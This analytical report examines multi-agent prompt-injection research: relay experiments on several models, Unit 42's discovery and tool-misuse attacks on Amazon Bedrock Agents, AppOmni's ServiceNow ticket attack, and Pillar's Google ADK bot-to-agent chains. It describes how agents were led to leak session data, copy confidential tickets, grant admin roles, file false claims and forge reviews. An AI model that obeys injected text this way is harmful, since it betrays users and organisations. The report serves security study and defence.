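| Model | Fake repair, one agent | Fake repair, several agents | Fake login, one agent | Fake login, several agents |
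|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% | 11% | 69% |

The two largest differences between the single-agent and multi-agent results were for Sonnet 4.6 on the fake repair and GPT-5.4 on the fake login. Both models mostly resisted the attack as a single agent but gave way when several copies of the same model shared the work. Where the single agent already failed nearly every time, dividing the work could not make the results much worse.

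Only GPT-5.2 leaked session data less often in the multi-agent version. The researchers read the logs of the failed attacks on the two GPT models in that version and found that 22 of 26 had failed because an agent wrongly concluded that the system lacked a tool it needed. The same mistake would have stopped a legitimate task, so better security doesn't explain GPT-5.2's lower leak rate.

These figures combine three conditions: standard instructions, instructions with added safety rules (including one to ignore orders from third parties in web content), and a setting that makes each agent write a plan before acting. With the safety rules, the fake repair never worked against Sonnet 4.6, so all 21 successful attacks on its multi-agent version came from the other 24 runs, a rate of 88%, compared with 2 out of 24 for the single agent. But the rules barely helped the multi-agent version of GPT-5.2,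 and they made no difference to either version of Sonnet 4.5 on the fake login page. Planning did not reliably help either. It raised the success rate of the fake repair against GPT-5.2's multi-agent version from 33% to 75%, and in some logs planning had strengthened the agents' belief that the repair was genuinely required.

With the fake repair, single agents given the safety rules often never opened the planted forum post. In the multi-agent version, the agents reached the post about as often with the rules as without them. Malla and Siby attribute this to each agent seeing only a fragment of the task.

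The set-up favours the attacker in some respects. The user tells the assistant to apply fixes from forums and, in the login test, to follow the link in the email, so the agents have some reason to trust what they find. Uploading a settings file also looks less alarming than running an unknown program, and a model that uploads the file might refuse to run the program. The results are good evidence that dividing work among agents can still weaken a 2026 model's resistance to a malicious request relayed by another agent, but they can't be used to estimate how often such a model would run malicious code.

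## Amazon Bedrock Agents: reaching the agents behind a supervisor

In the relay experiments, the attacker planted text on the web and waited for an agent to read it. An attacker can also be an ordinary chat user, who sees one assistant and may not know how many agents work behind it. In a study published on April 3, 2026, Unit 42 examined how such a user could find the hidden agents on Amazon Bedrock and send instructions to one of them.

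Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, and the study advertises the company's products for protecting AI systems. The company benefits if readers worry about these attacks. But the study also reports that a protection already built into Amazon's service stopped every attack, which gives readers less reason to buy another one.

### The test application

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers AI models to its customers through a service called Bedrock. Bedrock Agents is a layer on top for building agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports multi-agent collaboration* (2025) announced the general release of a feature that joins several agents into a team. A supervisor, Amazon's name for the orchestrator, directs the other agents, called collaborators. AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of a mortgage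 assistant, in which one collaborator handles existing mortgages, another handles new applications and a third answers general questions. The developer describes each collaborator's role in ordinary language, and the supervisor assigns work based on those descriptions.

Unit 42 ran its attacks in its own AWS accounts, on a sample application that AWS publishes for training workshops, and did not attack any company's live system. The application helps people manage their energy use. It has a supervisor agent and three collaborators: one forecasts consumption, one advises on solar panels and one reduces demand at peak times.

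The researchers tested it under these assumptions:

- The attacker is a legitimate user with access to the chat window.
- Every agent runs on Amazon's Nova Premier model.
- The developer has left AWS's prompt templates unchanged. A prompt template is the fixed text that the service wraps around each request before the model reads it.
- Bedrock Guardrails, the service's content filter, is off. So is pre-processing, an extra step in which a model judges whether the user's message is safe before the agents start work.

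The agents therefore all used the same model and were equally unprotected, so the application had no least-protected agent like the broadband company's ticket sorter. The study can show whether a user can reach hidden agents, but not that those agents are easier to mislead than the supervisor.

### Two routes to a collaborator

A developer on Bedrock chooses between two modes. In supervisor mode, the supervisor reads every request, divides it into tasks, sends these to collaborators and combines their answers. In supervisor with routing mode, a lightweight router reads each request first. To save time, it sends simple requests straight to the matching collaborator, which answers the user without involving the supervisor. It sends complex or ambiguous requests to the supervisor. At the broadband company, a request to change an address might go directly to the records agent, while a complaint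 about three months of wrong bills would go through the supervisor.

In supervisor mode, a model reads the attacker's message, decides which agent should handle it and usually rewords the task. The rewording can make an attack fail, as it did in one of the malware tests with a narrow tool. In routing mode, a simple message is passed on without rewording, but the attacker has to get the router to choose the intended agent.

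The router sorts messages by subject and is not a security check. It can send messages to the wrong agent even without an attacker. In *Avoiding Incorrect Routing in Bedrock Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a question on an AWS forum, a developer describes a chatbot with one agent for adding items and another for viewing them. When a user asked to view items just after adding one, the router sometimes picked the adding agent, which replied that it could not view items. If a company relied on the router to keep users away from a powerful agent, a similar mistake could let a user reach it.

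### Finding agents the user cannot see

The attacker first works out which mode the system is running in. The router's template and the supervisor's template each contain elements that the other lacks. Unit 42 wrote a message that called for different replies depending on which elements were present, so the reply in the chat window showed which component had processed the message.

To write such a message, an attacker has to know what the templates contain. That was easy in this test because the application used the default templates. AWS's *Enhance agent's accuracy using advanced prompt templates in Amazon Bedrock* explains that every new agent starts with these, including one for routing, and that developers can edit them. Heavy editing might defeat this particular message, but it probably wouldn't stop an attacker from finding another difference in how the two modes behave.

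The attacker next has to learn which collaborators exist. The supervisor has that information, so the attacker's question must reach it. Every message reaches the supervisor in supervisor mode, but in routing mode the question must be too broad for any one collaborator so that the router escalates it. Unit 42 used a message asking about the whole team's abilities, which was broad enough to work in both modes.

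AWS's standard supervisor template instructs the model not to reveal its tools or agents. The researchers got around this by asking for a general description of what each collaborator could do. The supervisor's answer left out exact names and identifiers, but it described the collaborators' jobs well enough for an attacker to refer to each one without them.

To switch targets, sending one reusable discovery message would take far less effort than the roughly 46 attempts that the broadband company's attacker could spend searching, though this doesn't count the work of writing the message. Unit 42 gives no number of trials or success rates for this or any other stage, so its results show that discovery is possible but not how reliable it is.

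### Delivering a message and using it

Once the attacker knows the mode and the collaborators, they can send a message to a particular collaborator. In supervisor mode, Unit 42 identified the target by its job and told the supervisor to pass the message along unchanged. In routing mode, Unit 42 filled the message with clear references to the target's subject, and the router forwarded it to the target.

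Addressing a collaborator breaks no rule in itself, since these agents exist to serve users and an ordinary question about solar panels also reaches the solar agent. In supervisor mode, the attacker gains control over the wording. The supervisor normally interprets a request before delegating it, but an instruction to copy the request exactly makes it pass on the attacker's own words.

The researchers then demonstrated three attacks:

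| Attack | Target and mode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting instructions | Solar panel agent, supervisor mode | A paraphrase of the agent's role, abilities and operating rules |
| Extracting tool details | Peak demand agent, routing mode | Each tool's purpose, required inputs and expected outputs |
| Misusing a tool | Solar panel agent, supervisor mode | A support ticket with false content written by the attacker |

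Neither extraction does much damage alone, unless a developer has put secrets in the instructions. They are mainly useful as preparation, because someone who knows what inputs a tool requires can write a request that the agent is more likely to turn into a valid call. Unit 42 presents the three attacks as a progression from leaked information to misuse, but the detailed tool list came from one agent and the misused tool belonged to another, running in a different mode. The study therefore demonstrates each attack but does not report one attacker carrying out all three against the same agent.

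The solar agent is supposed to open a ticket only for a solar panel problem it cannot resolve automatically. The researchers got it to open a ticket that reported an invented hardware failure and claimed a refund and free credits. The tool call log showed the content the attacker had supplied.

Unit 42 describes this as a fraudulent ticket that issues a refund, which slightly overstates the result. The tool only creates tickets, and Unit 42 describes no payment system that acts on them. An employee who checks the customer's account would probably reject the claim, but an automated process might pay it. A customer could also get a false ticket by lying about a broken panel. However, the attack did bypass the rule about when to open a ticket, and a rule that exists only in an agent's instructions would protect a more dangerous tool no better.

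Unit 42 recommends giving each agent a narrow task and having it reject unrelated requests, but that would have done little here because filing a ticket about a faulty solar panel is part of the solar agent's job. Unit 42 also recommends strict checks inside the ticket tool, which suit this case better. The tool could reject any ticket for a fault that isn't in the panel's error records, even if a message had persuaded the agent to file it.

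### With the protections on

Unit 42 worked with Amazon's security team, which suggested the guardrail's built-in filter for prompt attacks. When Unit 42 turned the filter on, it stopped all the attacks. Amazon also pointed to the default pre-processing step, and Unit 42 confirms that both protections block the demonstrated attacks when properly configured. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

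AWS's documentation page *Prompt injection security* says that AWS secures the infrastructure and customers are responsible for preventing prompt injection in their applications. It compares this with SQL injection, where Amazon supplies a secure database and the customer writes the program that queries it. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but prompt injection is harder for customers to prevent. HKU SPACE's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a repost of an AWS article, notes that developers can fix SQL injection effectively with standard techniques, whereas indirect prompt injection has no single remedy.

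The successful block is useful evidence that the guardrail works against these messages, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who rewrites a message after seeing it fail. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to get past the defences they tested, but Unit 42 does not report doing so. The study gives no reason to think that a properly protected Bedrock application would fail. The ServiceNow attack, by contrast, succeeded with the product's prompt injection protection switched on.

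The filter can detect attempts to extract hidden instructions only in what AWS calls the Standard tier. Two of the three demonstrated attacks were extractions, but Unit 42 does not name the tier it used. A company would therefore need to run its own test to know whether it can expect the same result.

Unit 42 also does not specify whether the guardrail protected only the supervisor or the collaborators as well. Developers attach guardrails to agents individually, according to AWS's *Implement safeguards for your application by associating a guardrail with your agent*. Which agents had one matters most in routing mode, where a collaborator can respond to a request that the supervisor never handles.

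Finally, Unit 42 sent every attack through the chat window. The article reposted by HKU SPACE lists four points that a developer must secure against indirect injection: the user's input, what the agent sends to a tool, what the tool returns and the final answer. A hostile document that reaches a collaborator through a tool would arrive at the third point, and Unit 42 did not test that route.

### How realistic the unprotected version is

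The researchers turned off the protections before attacking the agents. That would be a strong objection to their results if the protections were on by default, but the guardrail is off until a developer creates one and attaches it.

Amazon's documentation is inconsistent about whether pre-processing is on by default. AWS's *PromptConfiguration* reference page for programmers lists the step as disabled by default, while the corresponding page for deployment templates lists it as enabled. In its security guidance, AWS advises developers to enable it, which suggests that at least some agents start without it. On balance, the configuration that Unit 42 attacked looks close to what a developer would get by adding no protection, although the pre-processing setting would need to be checked.

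Partial protection is probably common too. AWS describes stages of maturity for securing what goes into and out of a company's agents. At the lowest stage, a company checks at most the user's messages and trusts everything its agents send each other. At the second, it applies a guardrail with prompt-attack detection mainly to users' messages and the replies they see, and covers messages between agents inconsistently. A company at the second stage might well block Unit 42's messages at the chat window but leave its collaborator agents open to text that arrives some other way. However, AWS offers these stages for companies to assess themselves and gives no figures on how many are at each.

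Amazon has since begun to retire the product. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, Amazon renamed the service Bedrock Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on July 30, 2026. Existing applications continue to run, with no planned end date, so the study still applies to them. Amazon will not add newer models to the service, so a customer who wants a model that better resists manipulation may have to move to another service.

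An attacker would need to rebuild the attack for AgentCore, the recommended replacement. AWS describes routing mode there as "not straightforward today". A supervisor can still call other agents as tools, but customers must write their own code for a full multi-agent system. Messages that depend on Bedrock's standard templates may therefore fail, but the method of asking a supervisor about its team and then having it pass on a message could still work.

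The protections also change, because AgentCore has no direct equivalent of the separate pre-processing prompt, and a customer who relied on it has to build a substitute. But AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) introduced guardrails that can check calls to tools, models and other agents at a gateway outside the agent's own code. If the developer sends traffic between the agents through that gateway, a message that a supervisor had agreed to copy word for word to a collaborator could be checked on the way.

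## ServiceNow: a ticket-reading agent that recruited a stronger one

On Bedrock, Unit 42 had to discover the hidden agents before it could send instructions to one. An attacker on ServiceNow could skip that step because the platform searches for an agent that can do the job. In November 2025, Aaron Costello, who led research at AppOmni, disclosed that a user with very few permissions could exploit this search by writing a support ticket.

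ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage help desks and other office work. Employees report problems as tickets, which the software stores as records. ServiceNow's set of AI features, Now Assist, includes agents that read and change these records.

### How the agents find each other

Developers can place agents together in a fixed workflow, but Now Assist agents can also cooperate without one. When a task needs another agent, a component that manages the flow of work asks the orchestrator to find the most suitable one. AppOmni calls this agent discovery. It depends on three conditions:

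- The language model behind the agents must support discovery. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model or one from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and both supported it.
- The agents must be on the same team. ServiceNow automatically puts agents on one team when a customer deploys them to the same chat assistant.
- The agent being sought must be marked "discoverable". ServiceNow marks agents this way when a customer publishes them.

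All three conditions were met by default, so a company's agents could recruit each other even if the company had never decided to allow it. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer*, updated in May 2025, defines a discoverable agent as one that the system can call when it matches something a user says. An administrator who relied on that definition would not learn that other agents could also recruit a discoverable agent.

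### The two-ticket test

Costello used two agents that came with the product. One categorizes incident tickets by reading and summarizing them. The other, the record management agent, can read, create and update records in ServiceNow's task tables, which include tickets. He deployed both to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. He also created a low-privileged account that could write tickets but not read anyone else's.

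The attack then took five steps:

1. From the low-privileged account, Costello filed a ticket with a hostile instruction in its description. The instruction made copying text from a confidential ticket a condition of finishing the job, and suggested getting help from other agents if necessary.
2. The administrator asked the categorizing agent to process the new ticket.
3. The categorizing agent read the description and treated the instruction as part of its task. Its job is to read tickets, not change them, so the system brought in the record management agent.
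4. The record management agent read the confidential ticket and copied its description into the attacker's ticket.
5. The low-privileged user opened their own ticket and found the confidential text there.

The attacker used the same ticket to deliver the instruction and to get data out. They never talked to an agent and had no access to the channel where the agents worked. The instruction disguised the harmful action in the same way as the fake error messages in the web experiments.

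This attack closely resembles the relayed refund at the broadband company, except that AppOmni does not describe the categorizing agent as less protected than the other one. The attack entered through the categorizing agent because its job is to read text from people who aren't allowed to use the agents. AppOmni doesn't report the number of attempts or a success rate, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works.

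### Whose permissions the agents used

ServiceNow controls access to records with access control lists, which are rules about who may read or change what. The rules worked as designed in the test. They stopped the low-privileged user from opening the confidential ticket but let the agents open it because they were acting as the administrator.

By default, a Now Assist agent runs with the permissions of the user who started the task, not those of whoever wrote the text it reads. The administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket and edit the attacker's, so the rules permitted the whole operation.

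Both agents ran with the administrator's permissions, so the record management agent could access no more data than the categorizing agent. It was stronger because it had tools for changing records. The attack needed both the administrator's permissions and those tools. If someone without access to the confidential ticket had asked for the categorization, the attack could not have retrieved it. The attack's success therefore depends on who handles the ticket, but help-desk staff usually have access to more data than the people who write to them.

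Restricting the agents to administrators may have helped the attacker. The restriction kept the attacker from calling the agents directly, but it also meant that every run had an administrator's permissions.

Running an agent as its user stops a junior employee from using the agent to see records they couldn't open themselves. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* says it also helps with accountability, since the logs tie each action to a user. In this attack, though, the logs would presumably tie the copying to an administrator who had only asked for a ticket to be categorized.

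Costello also used more complex instructions to get an agent to give a malicious user new roles, including the administrator role. A role on ServiceNow is a set of permissions, so this attacker would keep full access after the agents had finished. Where the system could send email, he also sent information to an outside address. AppOmni describes these tests only briefly and does not name the agents involved.

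### The filter that was on

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the testing, but it may not have been set to block attacks. It is one of the guardrails in Now Assist Guardian, which runs on a language model. According to the July 2025 version of ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection*, the filter detected and logged attacks, and blocking them was optional.

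AppOmni does not say whether the filter was set to block attacks or only log them. If it was set to block, it missed this one. If it was only logging, it may have detected the hostile text and let it through, so the test would be poor evidence about the filter's accuracy. The result would still be a warning to customers, who could reasonably have assumed that a protection they had switched on would stop an attack.

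### ServiceNow's response

ServiceNow told Costello that the behavior was intended. It did not change the product in response to this report, but it updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings more clearly, according to The Hacker News. Costello agreed that this was not a bug in the AI and blamed the default settings.

ServiceNow is right that each part worked as designed, but customers can only take responsibility for a risky setting if they know about it. AppOmni found that even administrators were often unaware of the components that let agents discover each other.

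Costello also told The Hacker News that organizations that weren't closely examining their agents' configurations were probably already at risk. This may be too broad, because AppOmni says the attack works only when the agents' tools can run without a person's approval. In a later report, AppOmni says the record management agent's tool for creating records requires approval. Discovery was on by default, but AppOmni does not show that every tool needed for the attack also ran without approval by default.

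### Would the recommended settings work?

AppOmni recommends four measures. Three are settings that cost nothing extra, and the fourth is monitoring, which AppOmni sells.

**Supervised execution.** A tool in supervised mode waits for the user to approve each action. AppOmni recommends this for any tool that can change records or send email, and Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, gives similar advice for sensitive actions. It is probably the most useful of the four measures because a person can stop a harmful action before it happens. An administrator who had asked for a ticket to be categorized would have good reason to reject a request to make a stranger an administrator. The copied ticket would be harder to catch because an update to the ticket being processed looks routine. The approval request would need to show what the agent was copying and where it came from.

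Supervision also fails if the attacker can give the approval. AppOmni's January 2026 report describes such a case, a separate flaw called BodySnatcher. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret access token to all its customers, and anyone with that token could pose as any user by supplying that user's email address. Costello posed as an administrator and had the record management agent create an account with the administrator role. The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello couldn't see these requests, but he could send an approval in the administrator's name, and the agent went ahead.

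No agent recruited another in BodySnatcher, but the attack involved the same powerful agent as the ticket test. ServiceNow fixed the flaw on October 30, 2025, and removed the record management agent in response. CyberScoop reports that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. Customers can still build equally powerful agents. The weakness exposed by BodySnatcher would not have applied in the ticket attack, because the real administrator would have received the approval request.

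**No autonomous override.** One system setting makes tools run without approval even if a developer has marked them as supervised. AppOmni advises customers to keep it off. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists it as off by default, so most customers only need to check it. The main risk is that someone turns it on for convenience and removes supervision that other people rely on.

AppOmni advises putting agents on separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. If the two test agents had been on different teams, the categorizing agent could not have recruited the record management agent, even if nobody had recognized the hostile text. But some jobs need both abilities. A help desk may want agents to read a ticket and then update it, and a team that can do this can still misuse its tools. Such a team would be safer with a tool that could open and change only the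 ticket being processed.

Companies also need to separate agents in practice, not just in the interface. The BodySnatcher research found that an active agent could run without being deployed to a chat channel if the calling user had the necessary permissions. AppOmni therefore advises switching off unused agents. A customer can also stop ServiceNow's chat assistant from using agents, but then it can only answer questions.

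AppOmni suggests monitoring agents by comparing the tools they used with the original task. This suits the ticket attack, because categorizing one ticket should not involve reading another and copying its contents. It is harder to tell which tools are out of place in more open-ended tasks. An alert that comes late, as the warnings did in Malla and Siby's tests, could still limit the damage, for example by prompting the company to revoke a newly assigned role.

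The disclosure promotes AppOmni's own monitoring product, AgentGuard. AppOmni (2025) announced it on November 19 as a way to block prompt injection and quarantine malicious users on ServiceNow. The company therefore profits if customers believe they need monitoring. The disclosure contains no figures on how many attacks AgentGuard catches or how many harmless runs it flags.

By default, ServiceNow's own alerts cover sudden jumps in AI usage, repeated slow responses and agents stuck in a loop. The usage alert requires at least 5,000 uses and a 50% increase over the previous check. An attacker who copied one ticket would be very unlikely to set off any of these alerts.

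### Later changes

None of AppOmni's four measures changes whose permissions an agent uses. ServiceNow addressed that in December 2025 with role masking, which limits an agent to a list of approved roles. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* explains that the agent gets only the listed roles that the user who started the task also has. Without masking, it gets all of the user's roles. Chen describes masking as a required step when setting up an agent, but a hurried developer can still approve too many roles.

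If the record management agent's list contained only a help-desk role, an attacker could no longer use the agent to appoint an administrator, even when a real administrator had started the task. But if that role could read and edit all tickets, the agent could still copy the confidential one. Masking is much better at limiting damage outside an agent's normal work than at limiting misuse of that work.

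The weaker agent's list might also matter. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, an agent called by another agent can run under the calling agent's identity. If the categorizing agent's restrictions also applied to any agent it recruited, an attacker would gain new tools but no additional roles. ServiceNow does not specify whether this happens when agents find each other through discovery, so a company would have to test it.

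As of September 2026, agents still ran by default as the user who started the task. They could instead run as an "AI user", a separate account for the agent with fixed roles. This can be safer if the roles are narrow, but a company can use it to give an agent more access than the person calling it, and role masking does not apply to these accounts. A stranger might then benefit from the agent's privileges, much as a bot's account opened a gate in Google's ADK repository.

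ServiceNow has also tightened the rules on who may call an agent. New installations deny access unless an administrator has granted it, while customers who upgrade must opt in to this restriction. These rules would not have stopped the ticket attack, because the administrator was allowed to use both agents.

The filter's default setting is less clear. The March 2026 English version of ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* lists blocking and logging as the default for most of the AI features, but a page on the German site, updated the same day, lists logging only. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* warns that the filter may miss some attacks and advises customers to review the logs for a while before they turn on blocking. During that period, the filter records attacks without stopping them.

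ServiceNow still lets agents call on each other. Its *Now Assist AI agents release notes* list a new routing mode for an agent that needs another agent's help, introduced in the same update as role masking. The notes mention no change to the automatic teams or the "discoverable" default.

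## Google's ADK repository: a public bot that triggered a maintainers-only agent

An agent in one of Google's software projects could start another only by posting a comment on a public website, whereas ServiceNow's agents could find and recruit each other by default. The second Google agent accepted commands only from trusted accounts. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two ways a stranger could have got past that restriction. Pillar Security, where Dan Lisichkin is a researcher, published the findings on August 3, 2026, after Google had fixed the problems.

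### Repositories, workflows and tokens

The project is the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), the framework Trail of Bits used for its demonstrations. Its code is in a repository, a shared folder that also keeps the history of every change, on the website GitHub, where anyone can read it. Anyone can also report a bug by opening an issue, a public post that others can comment on, or propose a change to the code by opening a pull request. The proposed change takes effect only when a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, merges it into the main copy.

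Many developers build their own agents with ADK, so malicious code in the main copy could end up in their products. Security engineers call this a supply chain compromise.

Maintainers of busy projects automate routine jobs with workflows, which are scripts that run on a temporary computer, called a runner, whenever a certain event occurs, such as a new issue or a comment containing a command. To act on the repository, the script needs an access token, which works like a password with limited permissions. GitHub generates a temporary token for each run, but a workflow can instead use a personal access token, which belongs to a user's account and can remain valid for much longer. Anyone who copies a token can use it until it expires.

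### A comment that opened the gate

The ADK maintainers had put agents into several workflows. The triage agent sorted incoming pull requests, so a stranger could activate it by opening one. Its three tools let it read a pull request, add a label and post a comment.

Two other workflows ran Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent. One carried out the instruction in a comment, and the other reviewed the code in a pull request. Both started only if the comment began by addressing the agent by name and came from someone with a trusted role in the project, such as a member or a collaborator.

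Lisichkin noticed from the triage agent's old comments that it posted as "adk-bot", an ordinary user account with collaborator status, not one of GitHub's special bot accounts, so the gate would accept its comments. If a stranger could get the triage agent to post a comment with the right opening, that comment would start the privileged agent and give it the stranger's instructions.

Lisichkin tested this in a replica project of his own, using one of his accounts in place of adk-bot. At first, the triage agent ignored the injected text because its instructions were to check pull requests against the project's contribution guidelines. He then wrote a pull request that followed the guidelines and presented the comment as a routine step in triage. The agent posted the comment, which started the second agent. The fake error messages in the web experiments worked in much the same way.

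In an earlier pull request on Google's repository, another researcher had misled the real triage agent into posting marker text of their choice. But Pillar reports running the complete first chain, from the pull request to the second agent, only on the replica.

The maintainers had restricted who could trigger the more privileged agents but let anyone trigger the triage agent. This is sensible if the open agent cannot affect the restricted ones. Here it could, because the restriction relied on checking which account had posted a comment, and the triage agent controlled adk-bot, one of the trusted accounts. The check worked correctly, since adk-bot was a collaborator and had posted the comment, but it couldn't establish that a trusted person wanted the second agent to run.

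A gate that excluded adk-bot would have stopped this attack, but the same problem would return with any other trusted account an agent could post from.

The triage agent also shows that an agent's list of tools doesn't reveal all the harm it can do. None of its three tools could change code. On most projects a manipulated comment would at worst be embarrassing, but in this repository other workflows treated some comments as commands.

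### What the stolen token could do

The maintainers had connected the Gemini agent to GitHub through an MCP server that offered a limited set of operations. But they had not restricted the agent's built-in tools, so it could also run any command on the runner. An attacker could have the agent copy the run's temporary token, then use the token for operations that the MCP server didn't offer.

The token could write to issues and pull requests, but could not change the code or trigger other workflows. Lisichkin first thought this access was fairly weak. He then learned from another researcher's blog post that write access to issues includes editing and deleting other people's text. The token could also submit reviews of pull requests, dismiss existing reviews and change labels.

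He worked out how an attacker could combine these abilities:

1. The attacker makes some honest contributions to build a reputation, then opens a pull request that mixes a real fix with malicious code.
2. A collaborator looks at it, adds a label saying that it needs review, and asks a maintainer to review it.
3. The attacker opens a second pull request containing the injection. The triage agent reads it and starts the Gemini agent, which uses the token to alter the first pull request.
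4. The collaborator's comment now says that the change looks good and asks for an automated review. Below it is an approving review from GitHub's workflow account. The request for a human review has disappeared, and the label says that the change is approved.

A maintainer who opened the first pull request would see a record of a review that never happened. Lisichkin demonstrated the forgery in his replica, using his own accounts as the collaborator and the maintainer. A real pull request showed that the workflow account could also approve changes in Google's repository.

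The malicious code would remain a proposal until a maintainer merged it, because the token could not add it to the main copy and Google's repository did not merge changes automatically after a bot approved them. The attacker could influence the maintainer's decision with false evidence. A maintainer who relied on the earlier review instead of reading the code closely might miss the malicious part. Pillar did not test how often maintainers would be fooled, so the likelihood of success is unknown.

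### New workflows with more valuable credentials

The weekend after Lisichkin found the first problem, the maintainers added new workflows built on Antigravity, another of Google's coding agents. He reported these on Friday, June 5, so the weekend was presumably May 30 and 31. Google didn't receive his first report until June 2, so presumably no one had warned the maintainers about the pattern when they repeated it.

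One new workflow analyzed issues as strangers opened them and posted the results as adk-bot. When an owner, member or collaborator commented with a certain command, the other workflow wrote code to fix an issue and opened a pull request. A stranger could write an issue that led the first agent to post this command, which would again pass the permission check because adk-bot was a collaborator.

The runner for the fixing agent held three credentials: adk-bot's personal access token, a Google API key (which lets a program use Google's services), and a key to a Google Cloud account. A command filter allowed the agent to run only two programs, but one of them could launch others and the filter didn't check files the agent wrote. An attacker could therefore still run any code, including code that sent them the credentials. Lisichkin made a video of the full sequence, from a hostile issue to the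 theft of the bot's token.

It is unclear how much damage an attacker could have done with these credentials. The workflow declared permission to change the repository's code, but this applied only to the temporary token that GitHub generates. The fixing job instead used adk-bot's token, whose permissions are not public. Lisichkin acknowledges that they may have been narrow and that he could not tell whether the token allowed changes to the main copy of the code. Yet his timeline describes the token as still "broadly scoped" on July 2, with no explanation of how he knew.

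Google told Pillar that the cloud key's account had access to services including Vertex AI, which runs AI models, in a project dedicated to managing GitHub. The public record does not show how far an attacker could have got with either credential, according to The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue Could Trigger* (2026).

Cloud credentials in a workflow can give an attacker broad access. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack on the Gemini CLI repository in which a hostile issue led to editing rights over a whole Google Cloud project. That attack involved a different repository and different credentials, so it doesn't show what an attacker could access with the ADK key.

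In this second chain, the attacker may not have needed the fixing agent. The public workflow that analyzed issues used the same Antigravity script and had access to the same three credentials. If its agent could also run commands, an attacker could have stolen the credentials directly from that workflow. Lisichkin does not report testing this shorter route.

Yang and colleagues propose testing for agent pivoting by asking whether the attack would fail if the connection between the agents were cut. The first chain would have failed, because the triage agent could only read, label and comment. The theft in the second chain might still have worked. The first chain is therefore the better example of agent pivoting, even though its token was probably worth less.

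### Google's response

Pillar reported the two chains separately, through the program in which Google rewards people who find vulnerabilities in its open-source software.

| Date in 2026 | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Pillar reports it, and Google acknowledges the report | |
| June 3 | Pillar sends a video and attack scenario, and Google accepts the report | |
| June 5 | | Pillar reports it, and Google accepts the report |
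| June 8 | | Pillar sends a video and attack scenario |
| June 9 | | Date on Google's patch deleting the workflows |
| July 1 | Pillar shares a draft of its article | |
| July 2 | | Pillar confirms that the workflows are gone |
| July 9 | Google says it has hardened the repository and declines to pay a reward | |
| July 13 | | Pillar shares a draft of its article |
| July 16 | | Google assesses the impact as reduced |
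| July 21 | | Google confirms the fix |
| August 3 | Pillar publishes its findings | Reward decision still pending |

In response to the second chain, Google deleted both of the new workflows and a third that analyzed pull requests. Google explained in its note on the deletion that they processed untrusted text with broad repository credentials. The Hacker News checked the main copy of the repository on August 4 and found none of the three. The patch is dated four days after Pillar's second report, but that date doesn't establish when the change became public. In the reply that Pillar published about the first chain, Google said only that it had hardened the repository.

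Google declined to pay for the first report because the stolen token only allowed an attacker to tamper with a pull request, and a maintainer still had to merge it. The program does not reward supply chain attacks that depend on social engineering (deceiving people into helping). Google also said its other internal processes would have prevented exploitation unless the attacker used further social engineering. It gave Pillar an honorable mention instead of a payment.

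This rule is defensible for deciding payments, because a maintainer of almost any project can be tricked into accepting bad code, and Google would otherwise have to pay for many reports of that possibility. But it is a poor guide to risk here, because the attack would have forged the information that maintainers use to decide whether a change is safe. Lisichkin himself credits Google's safeguards, including human review, with preventing a compromise of the repository.

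Google made a similar argument about the second chain, saying that code had to pass through an additional internal import and review step before reaching the codebase. That step would make it harder to get malicious code into ADK, but it would not stop an attacker from using stolen credentials for something else.

Pillar recommends giving each bot a separate identity and making privileged agents require a form of approval that hostile text cannot produce. Later that August, Google also advised separate identities for agents in general, as Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) reported.

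### Pillar's claim to be first

Lisichkin calls this "the first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation" in a production system. Baba Aissa (2026) repeated the claim in *Google touché par une première*, an article for the French technology site Numerama that reported the very first attack by one agent on another in real conditions. Pillar was more cautious in Lisichkin's poster for the DEF CON security conference, *I'll just call you*, which describes the work as "one of the first documented" attacks of this kind that could lead to a supply chain compromise.

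The cautious version is easier to defend because AppOmni had disclosed its similar attack on ServiceNow nine months earlier. The ADK case still adds to that work. Costello set up the ServiceNow agents for his own test, whereas Lisichkin found the vulnerable workflows already running in a public project that anyone could write to.

Pillar ran the first chain in its replica, although the phrase "exploitation" in production suggests an attack in production itself. The Hacker News asked Pillar where it had demonstrated the second chain and whose credentials it had used, but had no answer when it published. The article also notes that the weakness was in the repository's automation, not in the ADK software that developers download. The demonstrations do not show that a criminal used either chain or tampered with a release of ADK.

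Other people had at least tried to manipulate the agents, and Pillar gave Google a log of the injection attempts it had seen in the repository. Some of these people may have been researchers, and an attempt to mislead the triage agent isn't evidence that anyone used it to trigger a second agent.

Public databases can blur this distinction. *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classifies the case as an incident with actual harm because the attack paths "demonstrated" the harm. By that standard, almost any successful security test would count as an incident. Counting such entries would exaggerate how often real attackers use one agent against another.

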